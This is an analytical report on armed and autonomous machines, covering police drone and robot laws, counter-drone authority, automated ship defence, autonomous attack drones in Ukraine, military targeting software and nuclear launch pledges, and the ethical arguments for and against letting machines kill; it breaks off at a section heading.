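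Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, infers that Skydio will not restrict what any customer does with its drones, and that its many police contracts therefore make armed police drones more likely. This goes further than Bry, who was answering a question about the military and did not announce a plan to arm police. But Bry's reasoning would apply equally to a police department. The EFF is also right that a company's ethical commitments are a poor substitute for a law, because the company can abandon them in an interview.

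### What state and city laws forbid

EFF said in June that a ban should cover both drones and ground robots, and forbid using them to harm people, whether with lethal weapons or with pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers. It also said that cities and states should not buy armed machines. San Francisco's ban falls short of this standard because it covers only deadly force by robots.

The EFF took the campaign to legislators in November. Several states already had laws against armed police drones, so Guariglia (2026) is too sweeping in writing, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that many lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law* lists seven states that had barred armed police drones by 2017, and Florida followed that year.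 Illinois General Assembly's *725 ILCS 167/18* (2023) is about as broad as a drone ban can be, since it rules out firearms, lasers, irritants and "any other lethal or non-lethal weapon". Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (2024) also bars police from equipping drones with weapons.

These laws apply to drones, so they would not cover a ground robot like the one used in Dallas. A New York City bill would write the police department's existing ban on armed robots into law but would not apply to drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

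Legislators have been much more willing to ban armed robots for civilians than for police. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a ban on armed robots that had no police exception. In his veto message, quoted in Police Magazine, he defended remotely operated robots that use less-lethal force to drive barricaded suspects into the open. In 2026 the Massachusetts House voted 155–1 for a bill with prison terms for people who arm robots. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reports that the bill would still let police use armed robots for bomb disposal and imminent threats. The bill does not seem to have become law.

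North Dakota has gone the other way and written down when a police robot may kill. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), which passed both chambers without a vote against and became law in April 2025, bars lethal weapons on drones but allows them on robots under these conditions:

- A person controls the weapon remotely, and it cannot activate autonomously.
- The purpose is to deal with a dangerous object, such as a bomb, or to prevent an imminent and substantial risk of death or serious injury.
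- If the target is a person, an officer on the spot could lawfully have used lethal force.

Police may mount less-lethal weapons on drones as well as robots, but must operate these by remote control too. The law comes close to a limited licence for armed robots, and it expressly excludes autonomous killing. But it defines a robot as a machine that works at least partly by itself, "without real-time human control". Read literally, this definition does not cover a fully remote-controlled machine like the one in Dallas, though legislators surely had such machines in mind.

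The bill's sponsor, Representative Jared Hendrix, had proposed stricter terms. A draft in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) would have required that no reasonable alternative exist, that a supervising officer approve the killing unless an emergency made seeking approval unreasonable, and that police report it to the attorney general within 24 hours. The committee adopted a different text, and the final law requires each police agency to write its own policy on who may authorise force.

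### Bringing down drones

Automated force is more likely to come into use on American streets through defence against drones than through armed patrol robots. The target is a machine, it can cross a stadium car park in seconds, and hardly anyone would object to stopping one carrying a bomb.

Until recently, only certain federal agencies had the authority to bring down drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* explains that agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments gained it in 2018. A local officer who shot down a drone risked breaking the federal law against destroying aircraft. In December 2025 Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act, which extends similar authority to state and local police and to prison agencies. The two departments issued an implementing rule in July 2026.

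The conditions for police to act against drones are fairly strict. Officers need one level of certification to detect drones and another to disable them, according to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2026), and police must also get airspace approval and notify air traffic control in real time. ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026) adds that each agency must designate an approving official. The drone must pose a "credible threat", and police must notify the federal government within 48 hours of acting, according to JD Supra's *SAFER SKIES Act Gives States Power to Block Drone Risks*. They may use only equipment on a federal list, which, according to an FCC order, names each system by make and model and includes operating restrictions.

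The permission therefore covers a named system and purpose, within stated bounds, and requires trained users and a report afterwards. Few police forces can use it yet, because only the FBI's training centre in Alabama can certify people to disable drones. By July 2026 the centre had trained staff from 46 of the country's roughly 18,000 agencies. That figure comes from *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants more training sites.

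Some states have passed their own laws. A 2025 Louisiana law lets police use "kinetic and non-kinetic technologies" against drones flying unlawfully, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders push laws to bring down drones* (2025). Kinetic means physical force, such as a bullet or a collision. A state cannot waive federal law, so Louisiana's officers presumably need the federal certification too.

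Usually an operator sees a drone on a screen and orders the system to jam its radio link, or to take over its controls and land it. Some products can do more by themselves. The American company Fortem markets an interceptor drone that chases an intruder by radar and catches it in a net. D-Fend, an Israeli company whose equipment takes control of drones by radio, has advertised an automatic mode. It is unclear whether any local police force may use such a mode. The federal list's operating restrictions would be a sensible place to require prior approval.

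Laws against armed police drones may not cover interceptors, which are drones designed to disable other drones. One Virginia General Assembly bill bans weaponised police drones but excludes interceptors from its definition of the term. The exception makes sense for an interceptor that uses a net, but would make less sense for one with a gun, which can hit a person as easily as a drone.

The federal government is also testing stronger weapons near civilians. The Pentagon has demonstrated high-energy lasers on the southern border, and in October it told its officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has completed a safety assessment of the laser system. Under an agreement that five departments announced in November 2026, the FAA will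 assess other proposed systems and can restrict airspace if it finds the safeguards too weak.

Stopping a drone can endanger the people below, whether the system uses bullets or radio waves. DroneXL (2025), discussing a proposal to let people use "reasonable force" against drones, warns of falling aircraft and stray bullets. A jammed drone may also fall, or drift somewhere more dangerous. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) points out that jamming can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners. In that article, Devin Kowalski, an FBI official, worries that even a harmless object dropped on a large event could start a stampede. If police shot down a drone over the event, its wreckage could also start one.

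Federal agencies counted more than 600 drone incursions around the US venues of the 2026 World Cup by June 20, and the FBI says it seized more than 700 drones during the tournament. Most of the pilots were probably careless rather than hostile. If so, an automatic system at a stadium would mostly face drones that threatened nobody, and a lost hobbyist's drone would be hard to tell from an attacker's by flight path alone. An operator can ask whether the pilot has been found, or wait to fire until the drone is over an empty road. Designers could program in part of that judgement, such as a map of places where the system must never fire, but a drone carrying a bomb might be heading for one of those places.

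### Private guards and borders

The SAFER SKIES Act does not authorise private guards to bring down drones. Some companies want to use drones against people. The EFF reports that Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida for autumn 2026. Its drones are meant to distract gunmen, crash into them and shoot irritants at them, and human pilots fly them remotely. The EFF doubts that demonstrations against stationary mannequins show much about a real shooting, and fears that a gunman aiming at a small drone could hit children running behind it. Axon, which makes the Taser, paused work on a Taser-armed drone for schools in 2022 after a public backlash.

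A 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission. The law covers only weapons that can readily kill or seriously injure, so it might well not cover irritants.

In 2010 Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, reported that South Korea was testing gun-carrying robots on its border with the North, and quoted the manufacturer as saying that a human should decide whether to shoot. In November 2022 the Associated Press reported that Israel had installed robotic turrets in the occupied West Bank that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software tracks the targets, and soldiers fire the weapons. US border officers have tried out unarmed robot dogs, according to the ACLU of Florida.

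### The case for arming police robots, and the case against

The best argument for a police robot is that officers can use it without risking their own lives, which gives them more time to decide whether to shoot. An officer who thinks a man is reaching for a gun may have only a second to decide, and may shoot him when he is reaching for a phone. Steering a robot from the next building, the officer can wait to see what the man takes out. Police who testified in North Dakota made a version of this argument for unarmed machines. Jason Freedman, the police chief of Grand Forks, told legislators that distance makes officers safer and less likely to escalate a situation unnecessarily. Others pointed out that a robot with a loudspeaker and microphone lets negotiators talk to a hostage-taker whom nobody can safely approach.

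Opponents think distance also makes killing easier. The Policing Project describes the worry that police may be more willing to use force against a figure on a screen than against a person in front of them, and adds that weapons can misfire and hackers can break into the controls. The EFF warned San Francisco in 2022 of mission creep, in which police get equipment for extreme cases and end up using it in ordinary ones.

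Both effects are plausible, and a single well-known killing in Dallas cannot show which is larger. But most of a robot's benefits don't require a gun. An unarmed robot can look around a corner, carry a phone to a gunman and give everyone more time. The gun helps only if police have to shoot and no officer has a safe line of fire, which is much rarer than the general talk of saving officers' lives suggests.

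### A gunman with hostages

Suppose a man has shot two people in a bank and is holding six others in a windowless back room. He can fire down the only corridor, so no officer can get near. Police have sent in a robot with a camera, a loudspeaker and a gun. Could firing the gun meet the policing standard, and would it matter whether an officer or the software fired it?

The first requirement is an imminent threat to life. Software can be trained to recognise a gun, but the person holding it may be a hostage whom the gunman has forced to stand at the door with an empty pistol. Whether the gunman is about to kill also depends on things outside the camera's view, such as a deadline he gave the negotiator ten minutes ago. An officer at the controls can hear the negotiator, but the software would have that information only if someone had entered it, and would still have to assess whether the gunman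 meant it.

Giving a warning is the easiest part. The robot can say that it belongs to the police, in several languages if necessary, and repeat the warning. The UN principles let police skip the warning when it would endanger officers or other people, or would clearly be pointless. No officer is in danger here, so the usual reason for shooting without warning doesn't apply. Police could stay silent only if speaking would put the hostages at greater risk, for example because the hostage-taker has threatened to shoot one if anybody comes in.

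The last-resort requirement is harder to meet with a robot than with an officer. An officer in the corridor might have to fire in self-defence, but police can't kill a man to save a robot, so only the danger to the hostages counts. As long as the hostage-taker is talking, the police can usually keep talking too. To judge that nothing else will work, someone has to know what the negotiators have tried, whether gas would harm the hostages and whether he is calming down. The robot's software might shoot accurately without having any of this information.

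He must also have a real chance to surrender. He might lower the rifle slowly, or turn towards the door still holding it, intending to give it up. An operator can tell him to put it on the floor and wait to see if he does. A bomb like the one used in Dallas removes that chance once it goes off, and in this room it would also kill the hostages.

If the man were about to shoot a hostage, an officer who fired a remotely operated gun to stop him could therefore meet the standard. Unsupervised software lacks most of the information the decision requires, so it could not meet the standard.

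In a more tempting, intermediate arrangement, the commander decides that the man may be shot if he aims at a hostage, and the software fires as soon as he aims, perhaps half a second sooner than an operator watching a video feed. Police commanders already give human snipers this kind of conditional permission, but a sniper can still hold fire if the man seems to be giving up. The software would have to make that judgement within the half second it is meant to save, and a mistake could kill a surrendering man or a hostage.

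That half second is almost the only advantage autonomy gives the police here. A military drone may need to act alone because the enemy has jammed its radio link or it has flown out of range. The robot in the bank is at most a few hundred metres from its operator, and the police can connect the two by cable.

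## Military decisions closest to full delegation

Armed forces have so far given machines the authority to fire mainly because a crew under missile attack has only seconds to act and a drone pilot cannot act once the enemy has jammed the signal. That authority goes furthest in ship defence, where automatic modes are more than forty years old, and it is growing fastest among cheap attack drones in Ukraine. Targeting software formally has no such authority, and drone swarms are still mostly experimental.

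### Ships and bases under attack

A sea-skimming missile flying at just under the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second. Radar cannot detect it beyond the horizon, so a ship may not pick it up until it is some 25 kilometres away, about 80 seconds before impact. A missile three times as fast would arrive in less than half a minute. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, the last line of defence, has a range of only about 1.5 kilometres, so it has roughly five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one.

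Once a sailor has switched Phalanx to automatic, it searches for incoming objects, identifies which ones threaten the ship, fires, and checks whether it has hit, all too quickly for anyone to usefully approve a shot. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, gives officers more say beforehand. They write rules that define a threat by features such as its speed, height and heading, and choose whether the system needs approval before firing at a match. In its most automatic mode it fires without approval, though the crew can still stop it with a switch.

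Governments accepted these modes because the decision is narrow. The target is an incoming threat to the crew, and very little else flies low and fast towards a warship in a battle. The gun also stays on the ship, so the crew knows what is around it and can turn the automatic mode off near a friendly port. At a UK House of Lords hearing, a questioner suggested that a system used purely for a ship's self-defence, in an obvious battle, could have almost full autonomy. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 similarly exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks and target only equipment.

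The machines still make mistakes. During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby American frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, hitting the Missouri with several rounds. The task was harder for the US Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 than for a ship's gun, because they defended a wide stretch of sky that friendly pilots were also using.

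### Finishing an attack after the signal drops

CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. A single small drone can need three to six people, and most drones depend on a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

The usual remedy for a lost link is "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the drone's software then tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this to Business Insider, as summarised in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. Drones can also lose their link without being jammed. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, connects through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellite.

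Some companies sell target lock as an add-on. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* mentions the TFL-1, a module that fits several models of drone. One such package guides the drone through the last 500 metres, according to the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe in *Lethal algorithms*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds.

Target lock doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person has still chosen the target. But if the drone has lost its link to the operator, nobody can call off an attack on a tank when an ambulance pulls up beside it, and the software might start tracking the ambulance instead.

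Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields, is less clear-cut than target lock. UNIAN reports that, according to Ukraine, the drones that lost their signal had warheads that activated automatically on detecting a target. If so, people chose the airfield and perhaps the type of aircraft, but software selected the individual aircraft for those drones to hit.

### Drones that choose their own targets

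The best-documented case of a machine choosing its target is a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Operators apparently programmed a small Molniya drone to fly to the station, where its software picked the exact point to hit, perhaps the propane tanks.

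About six drones flew together, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Investigators examining wreckage from the city found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The Russians had not encrypted the minicomputer, so Ukrainian experts could examine its contents. They found terrain images for navigation, and code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

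The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes doesn't need one either. The claim that the software chose a target rests mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, but the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. It seems likely that the software chose the target, but an independent examination of the code would be much better evidence.

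The machine's choice was also small. A person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, where civilians would probably have been in danger whichever part of the station it hit. McAuliffe's term, "partial autonomy", therefore fits better than the description in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), which calls the drone a fully autonomous weapon with no human involvement.

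Evidence for the other cases is weaker:

- **Russia's V2U.** Ukrainian military intelligence took apart captured drones and concluded that they can choose targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe adds that versions from late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. This is fairly good evidence of what the drone can do, but it does not establish what any particular drone chose.
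- **Ukraine's tests in Crimea.** Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had used a drone there that selects targets without contact with a pilot. An official's account of his own side's weapon is useful evidence, though he also had reason to advertise it. Meduza says nobody has reported deaths from these attacks.
- **Ukraine's Saker Scout.** The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that this drone can find and strike 47 preset categories of equipment, as well as infantry. That again describes a capability. If it has attacked soldiers without an operator's choice, it has gone further than the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia.
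- **Quadcopters near Bakhmut.** Ukraine reportedly used autonomous ones, but McAuliffe notes that they may have been following a pre-programmed plan.
- **A Latvian oil facility.** Two Ukrainian drones hit it by accident on May 7, 2026. One theory in the Latvian military is that they were looking for a Russian oil facility and locked on to the wrong one. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference.

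Terms for autonomy are ambiguous. For example, a CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if "end-to-end" includes planning the mission and deciding how to attack.

News from the front can also leave unclear which functions of a weapon are autonomous. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that have autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also select targets, but "autonomous guidance" may mean only that the drones can navigate without satellites.

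### Software that builds target lists

Unlike a drone that picks one fuel tank to strike, targeting software can affect a whole campaign. Ukraine's Delta system, which combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to a Ukrainian ministry cited by POST, the British parliament's research office. Britain is building its own network, the Digital Targeting Web, and expected the first parts in 2026.

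American forces used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Early in the war, a US strike hit an elementary school next to a naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target from outdated data and that the people checking it missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike may have been a war crime.

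Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. Even 15 minutes per target would add up to 250 hours of work. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. That is formally true, but the software also determines how many targets an officer receives, and therefore how much time the officer has for each.

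Using less software might not have saved the school. According to NDTV, some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatic checks could catch such errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This is a good use of automation because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to review and kills nobody. Comparing maps would not help if no public map showed the building correctly.

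### Swarms

In a true swarm, drones share information and divide the work among themselves. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has reportedly supplied software that lets a few drones do this in combat, with people choosing the target and the drones working out when and in what order to strike. Several drones flying together are not necessarily a swarm. The group over Zaporizhzhia was transmitting no radio signals, so its members were probably not coordinating by radio.

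Drones that find their own targets are attractive because one operator could control many of them, but this also makes it hard for the operator to approve each strike. If 20 drones each find a target within the same minute, the operator has three seconds for each decision. The operator could instead approve the whole attack beforehand, but would then be relying on software to tell tanks from tractors.

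The Pentagon wants to find out what such groups can do. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* describes Swarm Forge, a project that pairs combat units with technology developers to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The project is experimental and does not authorise any drone to attack.

### What governments said in 2026

The Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. It says a person currently initiates actions, but that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

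The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This does not strictly contradict the doctrine's prediction, which is in a chapter on the future, but only if "always" describes current practice. Even current practice has an exception, since Phalanx can choose and shoot at a missile by itself. The official may not have counted Phalanx as AI, or its shots as critical operational decisions, but either reading makes the reassurance much weaker.

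On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. US Southern Command had set up its own body with almost the same name in April. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

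The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to start work by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not arrive.

Despite the command's name, its approved mission is mainly to build and supply large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons. People could pilot many of these remotely, and the mission as reported does not permit any weapon to choose whom to kill. But an organisation that must control thousands of drones will have a strong reason to ask for that permission.

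In May 2026 Al Carns, then Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said this was consistent with government policy, and he may well be right, because the 2022 policy requires only "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Campaigners quoted by Computer Weekly call the ministry's claims about such weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". They have a point if the policy allows ministers both to insist on a human in the loop and to remove one when required.

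Britain has since changed prime minister but continues to invest. In August the new government made a deal to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, Cole and Wilkinson report. Another minister, Luke Pollard, told parliament that people must remain responsible for the use of force, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

France has used firmer language. In 2019 its defence minister, Florence Parly, said France refused to entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine beyond human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee endorsed that refusal but accepted partially autonomous weapons if commanders set their limits. This could allow a drone to choose among targets in an area its commander has defined.

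China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them narrowly. Its 2018 paper for UN talks described them as weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once started, that kill indiscriminately and that learn to exceed what people expect of them. Few generals would want such a weapon, and the definition would exclude a drone that its operator could switch off.

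Russia accepts that people should control weapons, but wants each state to decide how and argues that existing law is enough. Israel also opposes a new treaty and says that human judgement will remain part of any use of force. Since the 1990s, its Harpy drone has been able to circle over an area, detect a radar and dive on it without further instructions. Israel's army has used software to produce target lists in Gaza, and Israel describes this software as a tool for analysts.

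None of these positions rules out all machine selection of targets.

### Nuclear launch

The decision to launch nuclear weapons is the one governments most widely agree to keep for people. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have said so publicly.

| State | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a joint paper with Britain and France, and a 2024 statement with China |
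| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | Its 2022 defence AI strategy and the joint paper |
| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing the decision | The joint paper, for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | A statement by presidents Xi and Biden in November 2024 |
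| Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | No comparable national pledge apparent | |

These are political statements that a later government can drop. They are not in any treaty, and foreign inspectors cannot look at the software. Some US lawmakers have proposed putting the American commitment into law.

The missing Russian pledge matters because of Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to retaliate after an attack had killed its leaders. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership first had to enable it. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leaders was lost, a crew in a bunker could order the launch. The system, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand", therefore seems to have left the last step to people. Russian officers have said that it still exists. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law requires a strike "automatically and immediately"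 if an attack endangers its command system. This may only mean that officers have orders in advance, but the law does little to ensure that anyone would deliberate before a strike.

The pledges also leave out much of what happens before a launch. The US–China statement covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could detect the supposed attack, pick the targets for retaliation and recommend an option to the president without either country breaking its pledge. The American, British and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision, but it commits those countries only to human involvement in those actions, so AI could still be used in them.

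False warnings are the most obvious danger. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. Petrov could doubt the system partly because it was new and its report looked odd. An officer might find it harder to doubt software that combined satellite data, radar and intercepted messages into a single high-confidence assessment, especially if the software had been right for years.

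AI advice could also narrow the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and after detection and briefings a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. If the software has ranked the options and left some out, the president has little chance of finding out which ones in that time.

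## Whether a machine should be allowed to kill at all

The governments that promise human control over nuclear weapons have made much looser commitments about smaller ones. An authority considering a licence for an autonomous weapon therefore has to decide for itself whether software should ever select whom to kill. Opponents mostly argue that this violates human dignity and risks making force too easy to use. Supporters answer that machines may obey the law better than soldiers do, and that some defences fail if a person must approve each shot.

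### Dignity

The best-known version of the dignity argument comes from a South African human rights lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, reasons roughly like this:

1. Killing a person, even an enemy soldier, requires a human being to decide on that death and take on the moral cost of it.
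2. When an autonomous weapon selects the person, no human being has made that decision.
3. It is therefore wrong to let such a weapon kill people, however accurate it is.

Heyns treats this as an overriding consideration, so it would apply even if the weapons saved lives on average. Human Rights Watch instead stresses that these machines are not living beings, so they cannot understand or respect the value of a human life.

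Artillery is a problem for that second version. A shell understands nothing either, and a gun crew firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away usually never sees the people it kills. Human Rights Watch could answer that a shell does not determine whom to kill, but then the objection is about who makes the choice, which is Heyns's argument. Artillery is not a counterexample to his version, because an officer chose to shell that position at that time, for a reason.

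Mines are a harder test of the principle, since nobody decides whom a mine will kill. Heyns counts this among the reasons for the ban on anti-personnel mines, but the campaign against them was mostly about the civilians they went on killing for decades after a war. Anti-tank mines remain legal, although they can kill a tank's crew. In 2025 five countries bordering Russia gave notice that they were leaving the anti-personnel mine treaty, so their governments evidently don't treat the principle as overriding.

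Not all opponents of autonomous weapons take Heyns's first premise literally either. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on them, says in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that it is hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. Anyone who took the premise literally should worry about such a mine, because it could kill the vehicle's crew.

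The second premise is true of some autonomous weapons but not others. An officer who releases one for ten minutes over a trench full of enemy soldiers decides on their deaths about as much as an artillery officer does, but an officer who releases one over a city for a week decides little more about who dies than someone laying mines.

Heyns also points out that soldiers sometimes show mercy to people they could lawfully kill. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its crew held back and led him to their lines. A distant gun crew could not have done that, but an autonomous drone would often replace a pilot who could. The dignity argument is strongest when a machine replaces a person who could have looked at the target.

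In August 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line. In a similar appeal in 2023, they called for international law to prohibit machines with the power to take lives without human involvement, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. PBS News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that the newer appeal does not call for a blanket ban.

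A rule that lets machines target objects but not people is difficult to defend on grounds of dignity alone. A missile that targets a ship kills the sailors aboard, and it's unclear why their deaths should need less human thought than an infantryman's. The practical case for the rule is better, since a person can surrender within seconds and a warship rarely does.

### Obeying the law better than soldiers

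The American roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. The argument, much of which Heyns also sets out, runs as follows:

1. Soldiers break the law of war partly out of fear, anger and revenge.
2. A robot has no such feelings, and it need not shoot to save itself.
3. Engineers can build the law's limits into the robot.
4. A robot could therefore obey the law better than a soldier.

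For the third step, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each intended attack against a set of rules and blocks any that would break them. Some lawyers add that if such robots did better than people, armies might have a duty to use them.

Few people would dispute the first premise. In a 2006 US Army survey, about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported having hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged property, when it wasn't necessary.

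The second premise is true, but it supports autonomy less than it seems to. Robots "can shoot second", in the phrase Heyns borrows, because the worst outcome is a wrecked robot. But a machine that an officer steers from a safe distance has the same advantage, as with police robots. Many autonomous drones would replace pilots who are several kilometres from the target and have less to fear than a soldier at a checkpoint.

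The third premise is the doubtful one. It is easy to program a weapon never to fire at listed hospitals, but much harder to program it to recognise that a wounded man has stopped fighting. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, points out that sensing a rifle is not the same as judging who is carrying it and why. AI has improved greatly since then, and a current model might well identify an armed man among sheep as a shepherd. That would not satisfy Enemark, who holds that software only computes and therefore cannot make moral judgements. He may be right, but if a weapon reliably spared the same people as a careful officer would, those people would have little reason to object to how it did so.

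Heyns is more cautious. He expects that robots could comply in some settings, such as returning fire on a conventional battlefield, but not in others, such as when they must distinguish a fighter from a civilian holding a large piece of metal.

To get good evidence, researchers would present the same situations, with ambushes, surrenders and fighters in civilian clothes, to the autonomous weapon, to soldiers on the spot, and to remote operators whose software warns them of possible mistakes. They would then count the wrongful attacks by each. The comparison needs the remote operators because they are often the real alternative to the weapon. Independent investigators would also have to check the weapon's strikes after it entered service.

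No armed force appears to have published such a comparison. The Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin told RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, that his own observations and analysis support the idea that AI will follow the law of war better than people have, but he gave no figures.

A machine that obeyed the rules perfectly could still attack civilians if its data were wrong. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports a US inquiry's finding that the Minab school strike was based on outdated records, which still showed the school as part of a military compound years after the two had been separated. An ethical governor working from the same records would have allowed the attack.

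Enemark also objects to the benchmark itself. If a machine only has to behave better than soldiers, the standard for machines drops whenever soldiers behave worse. Heyns puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapons, which is reasonable when mistakes kill people.

### When a person is too slow

If an attack arrives faster than anyone can approve a response, a rule requiring approval leaves people undefended, and some of them will die. This argument holds for a ship's gun facing a missile, where the crew has only seconds to respond and the missile has nobody aboard.

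The argument doesn't hold when the attacker chooses the moment. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and an analyst could have checked it at any time in the years before the strike. Striking quickly can have great military value, since it gives the enemy no time to hide or hit back, but the hurry came from the pace that American commanders chose for their campaign.

One way to test a claim of urgency is to ask what would happen if the weapon waited ten minutes for a person to decide. A ship under attack might sink in that time, but a strike on a building would usually just happen ten minutes later, or be called off because someone noticed a playground nearby.

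Some cases fall in between. A rocket launcher that is about to fire at a town is close to the missile case, even though a crew is operating it. If a launcher is driving to a depot, it may disappear into a forest before anyone approves a strike. The attacker then loses an opportunity, but the launcher's escape doesn't put anyone in immediate danger.

Lost radio links are a separate problem from speed, though the two are often grouped together. A drone whose signal the enemy has jammed may have plenty of time but no way to contact its operator. Its designers could make it turn back or crash in an empty field. That would waste a drone and perhaps spare an enemy tank, which is a real military loss but very different from leaving a ship's crew defenceless.

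If both sides automate, each also has to respond faster and faster to the other's machines, and Enemark fears that fighting could escalate before people understood what was happening. A navy that automates its guns against missiles adds little to this danger, but it would grow a great deal if two armies let software launch counterattacks.

### Making force too easy

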